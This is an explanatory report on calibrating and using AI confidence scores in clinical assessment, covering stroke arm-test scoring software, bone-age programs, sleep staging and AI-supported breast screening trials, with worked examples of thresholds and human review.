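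However, a model can still score an unusual case correctly. In *ShiftGuard*, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 92% of the time when confidence was the highest class probability, but 82% of the time when it was based on distance. Adding distance to the other two measures made them worse at finding errors. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that distance scores are designed more to detect unfamiliar inputs than errors, and that no single score did best throughout a benchmark of medical images. A clinic using the ARAT could reasonably use probability to find borderline scores and distance to flag atypical patients separately.

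Chatbots can also state their confidence when asked, but the rating may be of little use to a clinician. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) asked three models to rate their confidence out of five on 318 cases. The averages were 4.1 to 4.2, and the models were about as confident on cases that dermatologists found hard as on easy ones. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), a model working without radiologists gave a confidence of 10 out of 10 for every answer it got wrong, so no confidence threshold could have caught those errors.

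### Checking model calibration

To check calibration, a clinic groups past cases, such as those from its local test, by the tool's confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of scores that were right. This table uses invented data for 200 ARAT task scores.

| Stated confidence | Cases | Average confidence | Right scores | Observed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
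| Below 60% | 10 | 55% | 5 | 50% | 5 points |
| 60% to 69% | 10 | 65% | 6 | 60% | 5 points |
| 70% to 79% | 20 | 75% | 14 | 70% | 5 points |
| 80% to 89% | 40 | 85% | 32 | 80% | 5 points |
| 90% to 100% | 120 | 98% | 114 | 95% | 3 points |
| All | 200 | 89.3% | 171 | 85.5% | 3.8 points |

The tool is slightly overconfident in every group. Researchers often summarise such a table with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of cases in each group. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), a study of radiologists, uses a version with ten groups. Here it is:

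(10 × 5 + 10 × 5 + 20 × 5 + 40 × 5 + 120 × 3) / 200 = 3.8 points

Small groups make the gaps unreliable. If 6 out of 10 scores are right, the true accuracy could be from about 26% to 88%. Even in the largest group, it could be from 89% to 98%, so the 3-point gap may be due to chance. Errors on different grades can also cancel out in the table's averages, for example if the tool is underconfident about 2s and overconfident about 3s. A clinic with enough cases should therefore make a separate table for the 3s.

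To set a useful threshold, the clinic needs to know how well confidence separates right scores from wrong ones, as well as whether it is well calibrated. A tool that gave every case a confidence of 85.5% would be perfectly calibrated here, but its confidence would not help anyone decide which cases to review. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) measures this separation with the AUC, which is about 0.77 for the table above.

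If a tool ranks cases well but is overconfident, the supplier can correct the numbers, for example by replacing 98% with 95%. This leaves the order of the cases unchanged, so a clinic that always reviews the fifth of cases with the lowest confidence scores would still review the same ones. Poor ranking is harder to fix because the software has to use information it previously did not.

### How stroke therapists used confidence scores

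Lee and Tok tested two ways of showing confidence to people assessing stroke exercises. They recruited 29 participants and analysed data from 27, of whom 9 were therapists with stroke experience and 18 were students or health workers with little or no such experience. Participants watched videos of stroke survivors raising a cup to the mouth and judged range of motion and compensation, first alone and then with the AI's output.

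Each participant used both displays, with 14 videos for each. One display showed the highest class probability as a number. The other used the distance method and showed the patient as a dot on a map, alongside dots for similar patients and the centre of each grade. Participants could open images of the similar patients and see how well the AI had graded them. The AI, a small neural network that the team trained, was right on 10 of the 14 videos with each display.

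| | Number | Distance map |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions with the AI, everyone | 66.1% | 74.3% |
| Everyone, alone → with the AI | 67% → 66% | 71% → 74% |
| Therapists, alone → with the AI | 71% → 69% | 80% → 77% |
| Rejected a right output (share of all decisions) | 20.9% | 11.6% |
| Accepted a wrong output (share of all decisions) | 13.0% | 14.0% |

Lee and Tok emphasise the 8.2-point difference in correct decisions. But participants were already 4 points more accurate in the distance condition before they saw the AI's output. Their accuracy rose 3 points from their own first judgements with the map and fell 1 point with the number.

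The therapists did slightly worse after seeing the AI's advice with either display. Each condition had only 126 decisions, so a loss of 2 or 3 percentage points is about three or four decisions and could be chance. A loss might also be expected when the AI is less accurate than the therapists. In the distance condition, the therapists alone were right 80% of the time and the AI 71%.

The map mainly helped participants reject fewer correct outputs, but it did not make them better at catching wrong ones. The display also differed from the plain number in several ways, so the examples may have helped more than the distance score.

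The paper's detailed results do not quite fit its design. They imply that the AI was right on about 78% of cases with the number and 75% with the map, instead of 71% with each. If so, people using the map did no better than they would have by accepting every output.

Twelve of the 27 participants first tried out different thresholds on past cases and saw how accurate the AI was above each one. They accepted wrong outputs slightly less often than the others, by 3.6 points with the number and 1.9 with the map. This group averaged 716 seconds on the assessments with the AI and 432 without it, while the others were faster with the AI. The therapists rated trying out thresholds as the most useful part of the system.

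In the paper's example, a user sets the threshold to 60%, and the screen shows that the AI was right on only 54.55% of the past cases above it. If the tool were well calibrated, that figure would be over 60%. A therapist who sees this figure learns not to treat a confidence score as the AI's actual chance of being right.

### The 93.6% figure for finding uncertain cases

Before the experiment, Lee and Tok compared ways of finding the cases a person should review. They tested 21 confidence thresholds, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and replaced the AI's output with the therapist's label whenever confidence fell below the threshold. They report average F1-scores of 93.6% for the distance method and 82.9% for the highest class probability.

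Since the therapist's label was also the reference standard, every case deferred to the therapist counted as correct. A method that deferred every case would score 100% without identifying any uncertain cases.

The distance method defers everything at many of the thresholds. The study's display shows three class centres, and Lee, Siewiorek and colleagues (2020), in *Opportunities of a Machine Learning-based Decision Support System for Stroke Rehabilitation Assessment*, scored both range of motion and compensation as 0, 1 or 2. With three classes, the highest confidence the formula can give is:

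e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰ + e⁰) = 2.718 / 4.718 = 0.58

The confidence of the nearest class cannot fall below one-third. The AI's own F1-score was about 82%, and most of the result could be predicted from that alone.

| Thresholds | How many | Cases deferred | F1-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.30 | 7 | None | 82% |
| 0.35 to 0.55 | 5 | Depends on the cases | 82% to 100% |
| 0.60 to 1 | 9 | All | 100% |

Even a method that ranks cases at random would average between about 90% and 94%. The reported result is in that range, so it is almost no evidence that distance identifies uncertain cases. Neural networks often give their chosen class a probability close to 1, so the method that uses the highest class probability may have deferred few cases at most thresholds. That would explain why it scored barely above the AI alone.

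The 93.6% also appears to be a mistake. The overall score for every other method is the average of its results for range of motion and compensation. For the distance method, those results are 89.21% and 94.14%, which average 91.7%. Another method scored 72.9%, although its model had an F1-score of 80.2% on its own. Replacing outputs with the correct labels should never lower a score, so the team may not have calculated the results the way they describe.

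A fairer comparison would have each method defer the same number of cases and then count the errors among the rest. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) avoids the scoring problem by putting deferred images in a separate review group instead of counting them as correctly classified. It also sets its thresholds on separate data.

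### How xAARA combines its models

xAARA contains 692 models, of which 198 score whole tasks. The others score phases of the movement or look for faults. To combine them, the system multiplies the probabilities that the models give each grade, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

combined probability of a grade = product of the models' probabilities for that grade / sum of these products over all grades

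A normalised entropy of 0.95 or more excludes a model, which removes only models that are almost guessing. A model that gave the grades probabilities of 0.15, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.45 would have a normalised entropy of 0.93 and would still be included.

Multiplication makes agreement very powerful. Suppose every model gives the four grades probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.60.

| Models that agree | Combined probability of a 3 |
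|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 89% |
| 10 | 99.9% |

Multiplying the models' probabilities is reasonable if each model contributes independent evidence. But xAARA's models learned from the same therapists' scores and analyse recordings of the same movement. If a loose shirt hides the patient's trunk, many of them may make the same mistake, and multiplying their probabilities will then give the wrong answer a probability close to 1.

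Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Only from Selected Evidence*, prove this for a simple case with two sources of evidence. Multiplying them gives the right level of certainty only if their errors are uncorrelated. Otherwise, each source should count for less, which means raising its probabilities to a power before multiplying:

power = 1 / (1 + correlation)

As the correlation approaches 1, the power approaches one-half, so two nearly identical models count as one. In the table, two identical models would give 60% instead of 79%. *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation* (2021) also finds that combining classifiers should reduce uncertainty less when they are more closely correlated, and notes that classifiers trained on the same target are usually correlated. Calibrating each of xAARA's models separately does not prevent the overconfidence, because it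 arises when the system combines them.

After combining the models, xAARA decides whether to report the result. If no grade has a probability of at least 50%, a correction step consults the whole set of models. Each assessment then has to pass three checks:

- **Compatibility:** the task score, phase scores and faults must fit rules that the team designed with clinicians.
- **Coherence:** the pattern must also hold across other patients.
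- **Observability:** the recording must provide enough evidence at every level.

The system sends incompatible results to a review list and marks those with too little evidence. When Ahmed and Rikakis audited every distinct pattern of results, they found 79.4% clinically valid, 9.8% plausible but unusual, and 10.8% invalid and in need of review. Because each pattern counts once, however common it is, these percentages do not show how many patients' scores a therapist would have to check.

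Ahmed and Rikakis also write that the system sends "the ambiguous 14–18% of cases" to review. That range matches the rate at which their two therapists disagreed about tasks and phases. For a new patient, the software does not have two therapists' scores to compare, so a buyer should ask what share of new cases the software itself sends to review and how accurate it is on the rest.

### Testing the 96.1% reduction in uncertainty

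The 96.1% figure is the fall in normalised entropy, from 0.599 for the model trained on single clinicians' scores to 0.023 for the full system.

A mathematical result from 1970 makes it possible to check whether xAARA's accuracy justifies this confidence. Santhi and Vardy, in *On an Improvement over Rényi's Equivocation Bound*, give Hellman and Raviv's limit on the error rate of a system that always picks the most probable answer:

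error rate ≤ entropy in bits / 2

If the probabilities are calibrated, the error rate cannot be higher than half the entropy in bits. For example, when two grades each have a probability of 50%, the entropy is 1 bit and the system will be wrong half the time, which is exactly the limit. With four grades, the normalised entropy is also half the entropy in bits, so the error rate cannot be higher than the normalised entropy.

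| | Share of scores wrong | Wrong scores in 788 exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Most that an average entropy of 0.023 allows | 2.3% | 18 |
| Reported | 5.8% | 46 |

xAARA made at least two and a half times as many errors as its confidence implies. It is therefore overconfident, as one would expect from multiplying the probabilities of related models.

This conclusion assumes that the entropy and the accuracy describe the same predictions, which the paper does not establish. Both come from the same 88 patients, but the team split them into three groups to measure entropy and describes five groups for its other tests, so the models probably differed. The entropy varied little between the three groups (standard deviation 0.005). If the probabilities were calibrated, the reported errors would require an average entropy of at least 0.058.

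Another comparison suggests that confidence grew faster than accuracy. Ahmed and Rikakis report 78.6% accuracy for a model trained on single clinicians' scores, so the full system reduced errors by 73%, from 21.4% to 5.8%, while uncertainty fell by 96.1%.

Overconfidence also makes the 50% rule less useful. If no grade reaches 50%, the normalised entropy must be above 0.5. Its average was 0.023, so this can happen in at most 4.6% of cases (0.023 / 0.5). A clinic that relied on this rule alone would review fewer than one score in twenty, although the two therapists disagreed on nearly one in seven.

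### How people respond to stated confidence

Badly matched confidence scores can cancel out most of the benefit of good advice. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) asked 184 members of the public to solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right on ten. The advice came with high, medium or low confidence.

On eight puzzles, the AI's advice was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw it. On seven others, the advice was either wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. People more often gave up right answers for wrong advice when the AI's confidence was high, and they usually rejected right advice when its confidence was low.

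The experiment probably exaggerates how much a clinic would gain by recalibrating a real tool. Its "calibrated" confidence was high only when the advice was right, but a calibrated tool that reports 80% confidence is still wrong one time in five. Its "miscalibrated" confidence was higher when the advice was wrong, while real tools are more often too confident about everything. The two conditions also used different puzzles. The result shows that people act on confidence labels, so a clinic should check that the labels are accurate before displaying them. It should not ask users whether the labels seem helpful, because participants' ratings of the advice depended more on whether the confidence was high than on whether it was justified.

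Well-calibrated confidence may not be best for teaching. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices learned to judge how likely it was that a white blood cell was cancerous. They practised with an AI that was 94% accurate, then took a test without it. Some saw the AI's original probabilities, which were poorly calibrated and often too cautious, while others saw recalibrated probabilities or plain categories. The study reports that the miscalibrated AI improved people's own calibration, possibly because cautious probabilities draw attention to difficult cells, while the recalibrated ones were often close to certain. This does not conflict with the finding that misleading confidence harms decisions made with the AI, because the test measured what people had learned.

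Developers also have to decide how finely to show uncertainty. The coloured lights in the Pakistani trial rated a whole recommendation, but software can rate each step or word. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared these options in a study of 192 laypeople. Each participant answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that newer ones have surpassed, and half of the model's answers were wrong.

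| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link to check | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 55.7% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | No significant change | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 31.8% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | No significant change | 64.8% |

Marking uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often, and showing an uncertainty rating for each step made them check outside sources less, so more detail did not make them more careful. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. The team calculated uncertainty differently for each display, so the level of detail may not be the only cause. Still, xAARA gives uncertainty ratings for the task, each phase and each fault, and seeing all those numbers might make a therapist feel less need to replay the video. A clinic could begin by showing only whether a score needs review.

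### A threshold for 200 assessments

The calibration table has all the data needed to compare thresholds. Suppose a clinician takes 2.5 minutes to review each deferred score, as xAARA's outside reviewers did.

| | No deferral | Review below 80% | Review below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases deferred | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| Scores accepted | 200 | 160 | 120 |
| Errors passed through | 29 | 14 | 6 |
| Accuracy of accepted scores | 85.5% | 91.3% | 95% |
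| Clinician time | 0 minutes | 100 minutes | 200 minutes |

*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) gives formulas for these measures. Coverage, the share of scores accepted, is 80% at the lower threshold and 60% at the higher one. Suppliers should always report it with the accuracy of accepted scores, because almost any tool can look accurate if it defers enough cases. *MedJev* (2026), a model that interprets medical images, was right on 62.3% of 36,286 test cases and on 92.7% of those it was most confident about. But those high-confidence cases made up only 14.4% of the total, so clinicians would have to handle the remaining cases, about 31,000.

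In the ARAT example, the first 100 minutes of review cover cases with 15 errors, and the next 100 minutes cover cases with 8. Reviewing the remaining 120 scores would take another 300 minutes and cover the last 6 errors.

This assumes that the clinician corrects every error, which is unlikely because the deferred cases tend to be hard for people too. If clinicians are wrong on 20% of deferred cases, the lower threshold leaves 22 errors (14 from the software and 8 from clinicians), and the higher one also leaves 22 (6 and 16). The second 100 minutes of review then don't reduce the number of errors, because the software is also wrong on 20% of the cases with 80% to 89% confidence. Review improves accuracy only where clinicians make fewer errors than the software.

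If they do make fewer, the clinic still has to decide whether the improvement is worth the time:

review if (tool's error rate − clinician's error rate) × cost of an error > cost of a review

Suppose the clinic considers a wrong score as bad as losing 30 minutes of therapy. If the tool is wrong on 20% of a group of cases and therapists on 10%, reviewing each case saves the equivalent of 0.10 × 30 = 3 minutes of therapy on average, slightly more than the 2.5 minutes it takes. The clinic should use the tool's observed error rate from the calibration table, because an overconfident tool's confidence scores would make review look less worthwhile than it is.

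A well-chosen confidence threshold might reduce radiologists' work in breast screening. *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident* (2025), a study by Verboom and colleagues described in an RSNA (Radiological Society of North America) press release, tested such a threshold on past mammograms from the Dutch screening programme. The AI decided alone only when it was confident that a mammogram was normal or suspicious. Otherwise, two radiologists read the images as usual (Healthcare in Europe). Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025) reports that this rule would have reduced radiologists' work by 38% on more than 41,000 mammograms, with similar rates of recall and cancer detection. When uncertainty was measured by entropy, the AI would have missed one cancer that radiologists had found. The study was retrospective,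 so it did not test how radiologists would behave if they read only the cases on which the AI was uncertain.

### Fixing the threshold before use

A threshold that performs best on one set of cases will usually do less well on the next, because it partly fits chance patterns in the first set. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), which tested AI confidence on brain scans, warns that coverage at a threshold chosen after seeing the outcomes is not guaranteed on new data. The clinic can choose the threshold using half of its test cases and measure the errors on the other half, keeping all of a patient's recordings in the same half.

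The sample also has to be large enough. At the 90% threshold, 6 of the 120 accepted scores are wrong, or 5%, but the true rate could be as high as about 11%. A clinic that needs to keep errors below 5% should test more cases before it accepts scores without human review.

*From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends setting the threshold after external validation that reports results for different groups, and sending any case outside the tested range for human review. Under that rule, a therapist assesses a patient with a splint even if the software's confidence score is 99%, unless the clinic has tested the tool on people with splints.

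Confidence can also be high because the software never detected the problem. *IMPACT-Seg* reports separately on body structures that its software missed entirely, because without an outline there is nothing to give an uncertainty score to. Similarly, if ARAT software does not detect that a patient is leaning, it may give a 3 with 98% confidence. The clinic can reduce the harm from such errors by reviewing some scores regardless of confidence, starting with any 3 that would let the patient skip the easier tasks.

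## Handling an uncertain or atypical patient

A confidence threshold works when the software reports low confidence in a score. The therapist then knows which recording to review and only has to decide what to do about it. A high-confidence score for a patient the tool was not built for is harder to handle. The software doesn't flag it, so the patient gets a sound assessment only if a clinician notices something unusual.

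### Signs of an atypical patient

Most of the signs appear before the software gives a score, so the therapist can look for them before that score has any influence.

| Sign | What may go wrong | First response |
|---|---|---|
| An amputation, a missing finger, a prosthesis or a splint | The software misplaces the joints | Score by hand |
| A second neurological condition, such as Parkinson's disease | The training data had no such combination | Score by hand |
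| A tremor | The software counts the shaking as failed attempts, or smooths it away | Score by hand |
| Poor hearing, eyesight or attention | The patient fails a task they did not understand | Explain again and repeat the task |
| An object, a sleeve or the therapist blocks the camera | The software fills the gap with a guess | Clear the view and film again |
| The score contradicts the rest of the examination | One result is wrong, or they measure different things | Replay the video |

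*Validation of portable in-clinic video-based gait analysis for prosthesis users* notes that some prosthesis users walk very differently from able-bodied people. Software can therefore locate every joint correctly and still give a wrong assessment of the movement, so checking the joint positions is not enough when a patient has an amputation.

Hearing and attention are easy to overlook because they have little to do with the arm. But the ARAT's instructions require attention, concentration, sight, hearing and sensation as well as movement, according to *Establishing Levels of Arm–Hand Activities in Stroke Patients*. If a patient misses an instruction and never reaches for the block, a score of 0 matches the video but misrepresents what the arm can do.

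Contradictions need interpretation. If a patient cannot straighten their fingers during the Fugl-Meyer but the software gives 3s for the pinch tasks, one of the two results is almost certainly wrong. But a high ARAT total may be correct in someone who hardly uses the arm at home. The same study points out that the ARAT measures what a person can do in a short test. Daily use can fall below that because of learned non-use, the habit of leaving the affected arm idle.

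### What to do about a doubtful score

When the recording is faulty, the therapist should correct the problem and film the task again. The new recording should count, whatever its score. Repeating a task until the score looks right will bias the result. If the software would give a borderline lift a 3 on 40% of attempts, the chance of at least one 3 in three attempts is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%.

If the doubt comes from the patient's condition, such as a tremor, filming again won't help because the condition will still be there. The therapist should score the whole test by hand, since the software may also have made errors on tasks where its score looks plausible. The therapist should also score later assessments by hand so that the totals stay comparable.

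If the recording is clear and the patient is typical but the therapist still can't choose between a 2 and a 3, a second clinician should score the video using the clinic's written definitions, without seeing either of the existing scores. Including a few undisputed recordings also helps, because a clinician who receives only disputed ones will expect a problem in each.

A clinician's first opinion can influence the AI too. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, describe an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial. The AI listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, and in 3% when it answered first. Telling the AI to think independently is a weak safeguard. Lopez and colleagues instructed theirs to analyse each case before considering the clinician's opinion, but that opinion still influenced its recommendations.

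A single expert who corrects the software's scores may also just replace its tendencies with their own. In *Benchmarking performance of an automatic polysomnography scoring system*, expert review of automatic sleep scores raised their agreement with one expert from 79.6% to 82.2% but lowered their agreement with another from 79.6% to 78.4%.

If the clinicians can't agree on a score, the therapist can report a range, which shows the disagreement. Sleep researchers have a similar problem. *Overview of the hypnodensity approach to scoring sleep* found that ambiguity was the norm in three sets of recordings, each scored by six to twelve experienced people, yet the standard method requires scorers to pick one sleep stage.

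The therapist should first narrow the range of possible totals by testing any skipped tasks. For the patient who leaned forward, the total was 51 if the 3 on the hardest grasp task was accepted and 45 if it was rejected. If the therapist tests the other five grasp tasks and the patient clearly scores 2 on each, the total is either 45 or 46. Both fall in the same outcome band, so the remaining doubt would not affect a decision based on that band. A range of 49 to 50 would span two bands and might justify a panel.

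Some scores should stay out of the patient's record, for example if the software scored the wrong arm, or if the patient has an amputation and nobody has tested the tool on such patients. Otherwise, the next clinician would see the score without the doubts about it. The clinic should still keep the score in an audit file, since deleting it would destroy evidence of the failure.

### Tools that refuse unsuitable input

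Some programs check whether they can handle an image before they report a result. BoneXpert estimates a child's bone age, a measure of skeletal maturity, from a hand X-ray. *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination* (Martin, Calder and colleagues, 2022) explains how its third version does this check. The program examines 21 bones separately and drops any with an unexpected shape or density, or with an age too far from the average of the others. If fewer than eight bones remain, it rejects the image.

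BoneXpert rejected 143 of 14,036 X-rays (1.0%) from two American children's hospitals. It rejected 59 because too few bones passed its checks. These images showed clearly abnormal bones, a badly positioned hand or poor image quality. It rejected another 80 because image processing had made them too sharp, and 4 because it could not use a forearm bone that it needs in nearly mature hands. The published rejection rate of 0.4% counts only the first 59.

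The refusals can be clinically useful because an abnormal hand may indicate an undiagnosed disease. But the check doesn't catch every unusual hand. BoneXpert accepted one with a missing finger because ten of its bones passed. The overall estimate may still have been sound, since the program averages its estimates for the bones it accepts, but a radiologist would need to look at the image to notice the abnormality.

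*A critical comparative study of the performance of three AI-assisted programs* (Pape, Rosolowski and colleagues, 2024) tested BoneXpert and two other programs on X-rays of 306 children in Leipzig, with equal numbers at each year of age from 1 to 18. Three experts supplied the reference ages.

| | BoneXpert | BoneView | PANDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, all ages | 7 (2.3%) | 62 (20.3%) | 0 |
| Refused, most commonly tested ages | 1.5% | 4.4% | 0% |
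| What it refused | Images that failed its quality check | 35 children under 3, and 27 with a bone age of 17 or more | Nothing |
| Typical error, all ages | 0.62 years | 0.65 years | 0.75 years |
| Typical error, most commonly tested ages | 0.66 years | 0.68 years | 0.65 years |

PANDA was as accurate as the other programs at the ages doctors usually test. But for the 100 youngest and oldest children, the figures imply a typical error of about 0.9 years for PANDA and 0.5 for BoneXpert. PANDA warns users when a child's age is outside its intended range, but it would in principle give a bone age for a chest X-ray. A buyer who compared only refusal rates would prefer the program that leaves all the checking to the user.

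Software can give a partial result instead of refusing entirely. BoneView gives "≥ 17 y" for the oldest group. Pape and colleagues count this as a refusal, but a doctor may find it sufficient. *High-precision automated bone age* explains that BoneXpert withholds its separate estimate for the wrist bones in girls over about 9 and boys over about 11 because these bones overlap too much on the image. ARAT software could similarly score the grasp tasks and withhold the pinch scores if the fingers were out of view.

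Refusals can also make users trust the remaining results too much. In a survey of BoneXpert users, *Autonomous artificial intelligence in pediatric radiology*, 48% of radiologists said automatic rejection was important to their trust in the system, and 40% said they never overruled BoneXpert. Validation studies may not justify that trust for unusual children. *A comprehensive validation study of the latest version of BoneXpert* reports only eight rejections in a study of 1,285 X-rays, but its researchers had excluded children with abnormal bone structure.

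Sleep-staging software shows how a poorly chosen rule can miss the most common kind of doubt. The software divides a night into 30-second segments and assigns each to one of five stages. Rusanen, Jouan and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective validation of automatic sleep analysis with grey areas model*, had their model flag segments for human review using this measure:

uncertainty = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄² + p₅²)

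Each p is the probability of one stage, and the model flagged segments above 0.6. The team applied the same rule to the votes of ten sleep technologists who had scored the same 50 recordings. The model flagged a median of 10.3% of segments per recording, compared with 2.4% for the technologists. Yet it flagged only 54% to 61% of the segments that the technologists' votes flagged.

Even that figure leaves out many disagreements. If five technologists choose one stage and five choose another, the uncertainty is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5, which is below the threshold. Only a split among three or more stages can exceed it. The same rule would be almost useless for the ARAT, because most of the doubt there is between grades 2 and 3. A threshold of 0.4 would flag a lift when the more likely of those two grades had a probability below about 72%.

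### How two breast screening programmes route cases

The largest studies of how to divide cases between software and clinicians come from breast screening. In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a consensus conference discusses it if either finds it suspicious. The PRAIM study added software called Vara MG to this process at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 461,818 women. At least one radiologist used the software for 260,739 of them.

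| Software's prediction | Share of women in the AI group | What the radiologist saw |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently normal | 59.4% | A "normal" tag |
| Unclear | 39.1% | No label |
| Highly suspicious | 1.5% | No label at first, then an alert if the radiologist found nothing suspicious |

The alert, or safety net, let radiologists reconsider an assessment without influencing their first reading. The software rated 3,959 examinations highly suspicious and showed the alert on 2,233 of them. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also found 20 cancers in examinations tagged normal, which they would have missed if they had skipped those examinations. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts involved cancer, but the team plans to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

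After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and recalled similar numbers for further tests. The unadjusted rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0. Radiologists chose when to use the software, and some used it for examinations tagged normal but switched to another viewer for the rest. This put more of the cancers in the comparison group, so an adjustment was necessary, but the size of the estimated benefit depends on how accurate that adjustment is.

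MASAI, a Swedish trial, provides stronger evidence because it randomly assigned women to two groups. In one group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for them. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women. The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The detection rates below come from an expert panel's paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

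| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI-supported method reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. The trial showed that this did not cause many more interval cancers, but not that the software prevents them, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more.

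Cancers that are hard to see can still get a low risk score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the version of the software used in MASAI on past mammograms. The software gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, a single radiologist would have read the mammograms for the other 55% of interval cancers. A newer version did no better on interval cancers.

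Other programmes hide the score completely. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A high AI score sent the case to the consensus conference regardless of their readings. The cut-offs in any of these rules may not work at a new site. Google's mammography software needed new thresholds when researchers ran it at 12 sites for *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

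An ARAT clinic could follow the same order as PRAIM. The therapist would score first, the software would show nothing for unclear lifts, and an alert would appear only if a confident software score differed from the therapist's. But the clinic could not expect similar results. PRAIM's safety net led to about one cancer diagnosis per 1,300 women, a rate too low for a clinic with 200 patients a year to measure. Most women screened also have no cancer, so a "normal" tag is more likely to be correct than any single ARAT score. And missed cancers are usually found later, whereas wrong ARAT scores are not, because the arm may have changed by the next assessment.

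### Choosing by relative accuracy and shared errors

How much weight an AI score should get depends on how accurate the software is compared with the clinician on that kind of patient, and on whether the two make the same mistakes.

| On this kind of patient | Approach |
|---|---|
| The software is clearly more accurate | Follow it, unless there is a specific fault such as a blocked camera |
| The clinician is clearly more accurate | Scrutinise it, and keep the clinician's score unless a check proves it wrong |
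| They are about equal and make different mistakes | Collaborate: both score independently, and a second clinician settles disagreements |
| They are about equal and make the same mistakes | Look for other evidence, because their agreement means little |

The argument for following software that outperforms clinicians is that their corrections can make its results worse. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 on a JAMA essay that makes this argument for tasks where AI alone is consistently better than people. Suppose every lift should be scored 2 or 3, the software is right on 95% of lifts and the therapist on 80%, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree on 23 lifts in 100, and the software is right on 19 of those. If the therapist overrules the software on half of the disagreements and chooses which ones no better than chance, accuracy falls from 95% to 87.5%.

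Rating bone age may be a task of this kind. Martin and colleagues took 121 X-rays on which BoneXpert and the original human rating differed by more than 1.8 years, and three experts rated them again without seeing either result. BoneXpert was closer than the original human rating to the experts' average in 85% of cases. The three experts were members of the study team, which included BoneXpert's maker, so an independent repeat would be more convincing.

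Shared errors matter most when the therapist and the software are about equally accurate. Suppose each is right on 90 lifts in 100, and a second clinician correctly settles every disagreement. If both are wrong on the same eight lifts, they disagree on only four, and eight errors remain. If they are both wrong on just one lift, the second clinician has to settle 18 disagreements instead of four, but only one error remains instead of eight.

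Amoei and colleagues propose that before adopting an AI tool, hospitals have clinicians record their own judgement on a set of cases, run the tool on the same cases, and count how often both are wrong. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, both are wrong on 1.5% of cases, about twice the 0.71% expected if their errors were unrelated. They suggest rejecting a tool if this ratio of observed to expected shared errors is above 1.2.

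That test is too demanding for most clinics. The team calculated that a clinician and an AI with unrelated errors would pass it in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. A small clinic can still use the counts to spot a large overlap in errors, such as when a therapist and a tool both miss leaning.

A bigger limitation is that nobody knows how accurate the software is for atypical patients. xAARA and the therapists are probably about equally accurate on ordinary patients, so collaboration suits most of those cases. For a patient with a missing finger, the clinician should score the movement and, if it is hard to judge, ask a colleague.

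### Keeping enough practice for the hard cases

If software handles the straightforward patients, clinicians may lose the practice they need for the difficult ones. A therapist who seldom watches ordinary movement may become worse at judging whether a movement looks normal. The problem would be severe in bone-age rating. At the rejection rate in Leipzig, a department that rated only the images BoneXpert rejected would rate about seven in every 300 children, many with unusual hands.

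PRAIM and MASAI largely avoided this because radiologists still read every mammogram. In PRAIM, they spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged normal and 30 seconds on untagged ones. They probably got less practice from the tagged mammograms, but they kept seeing normal breasts.

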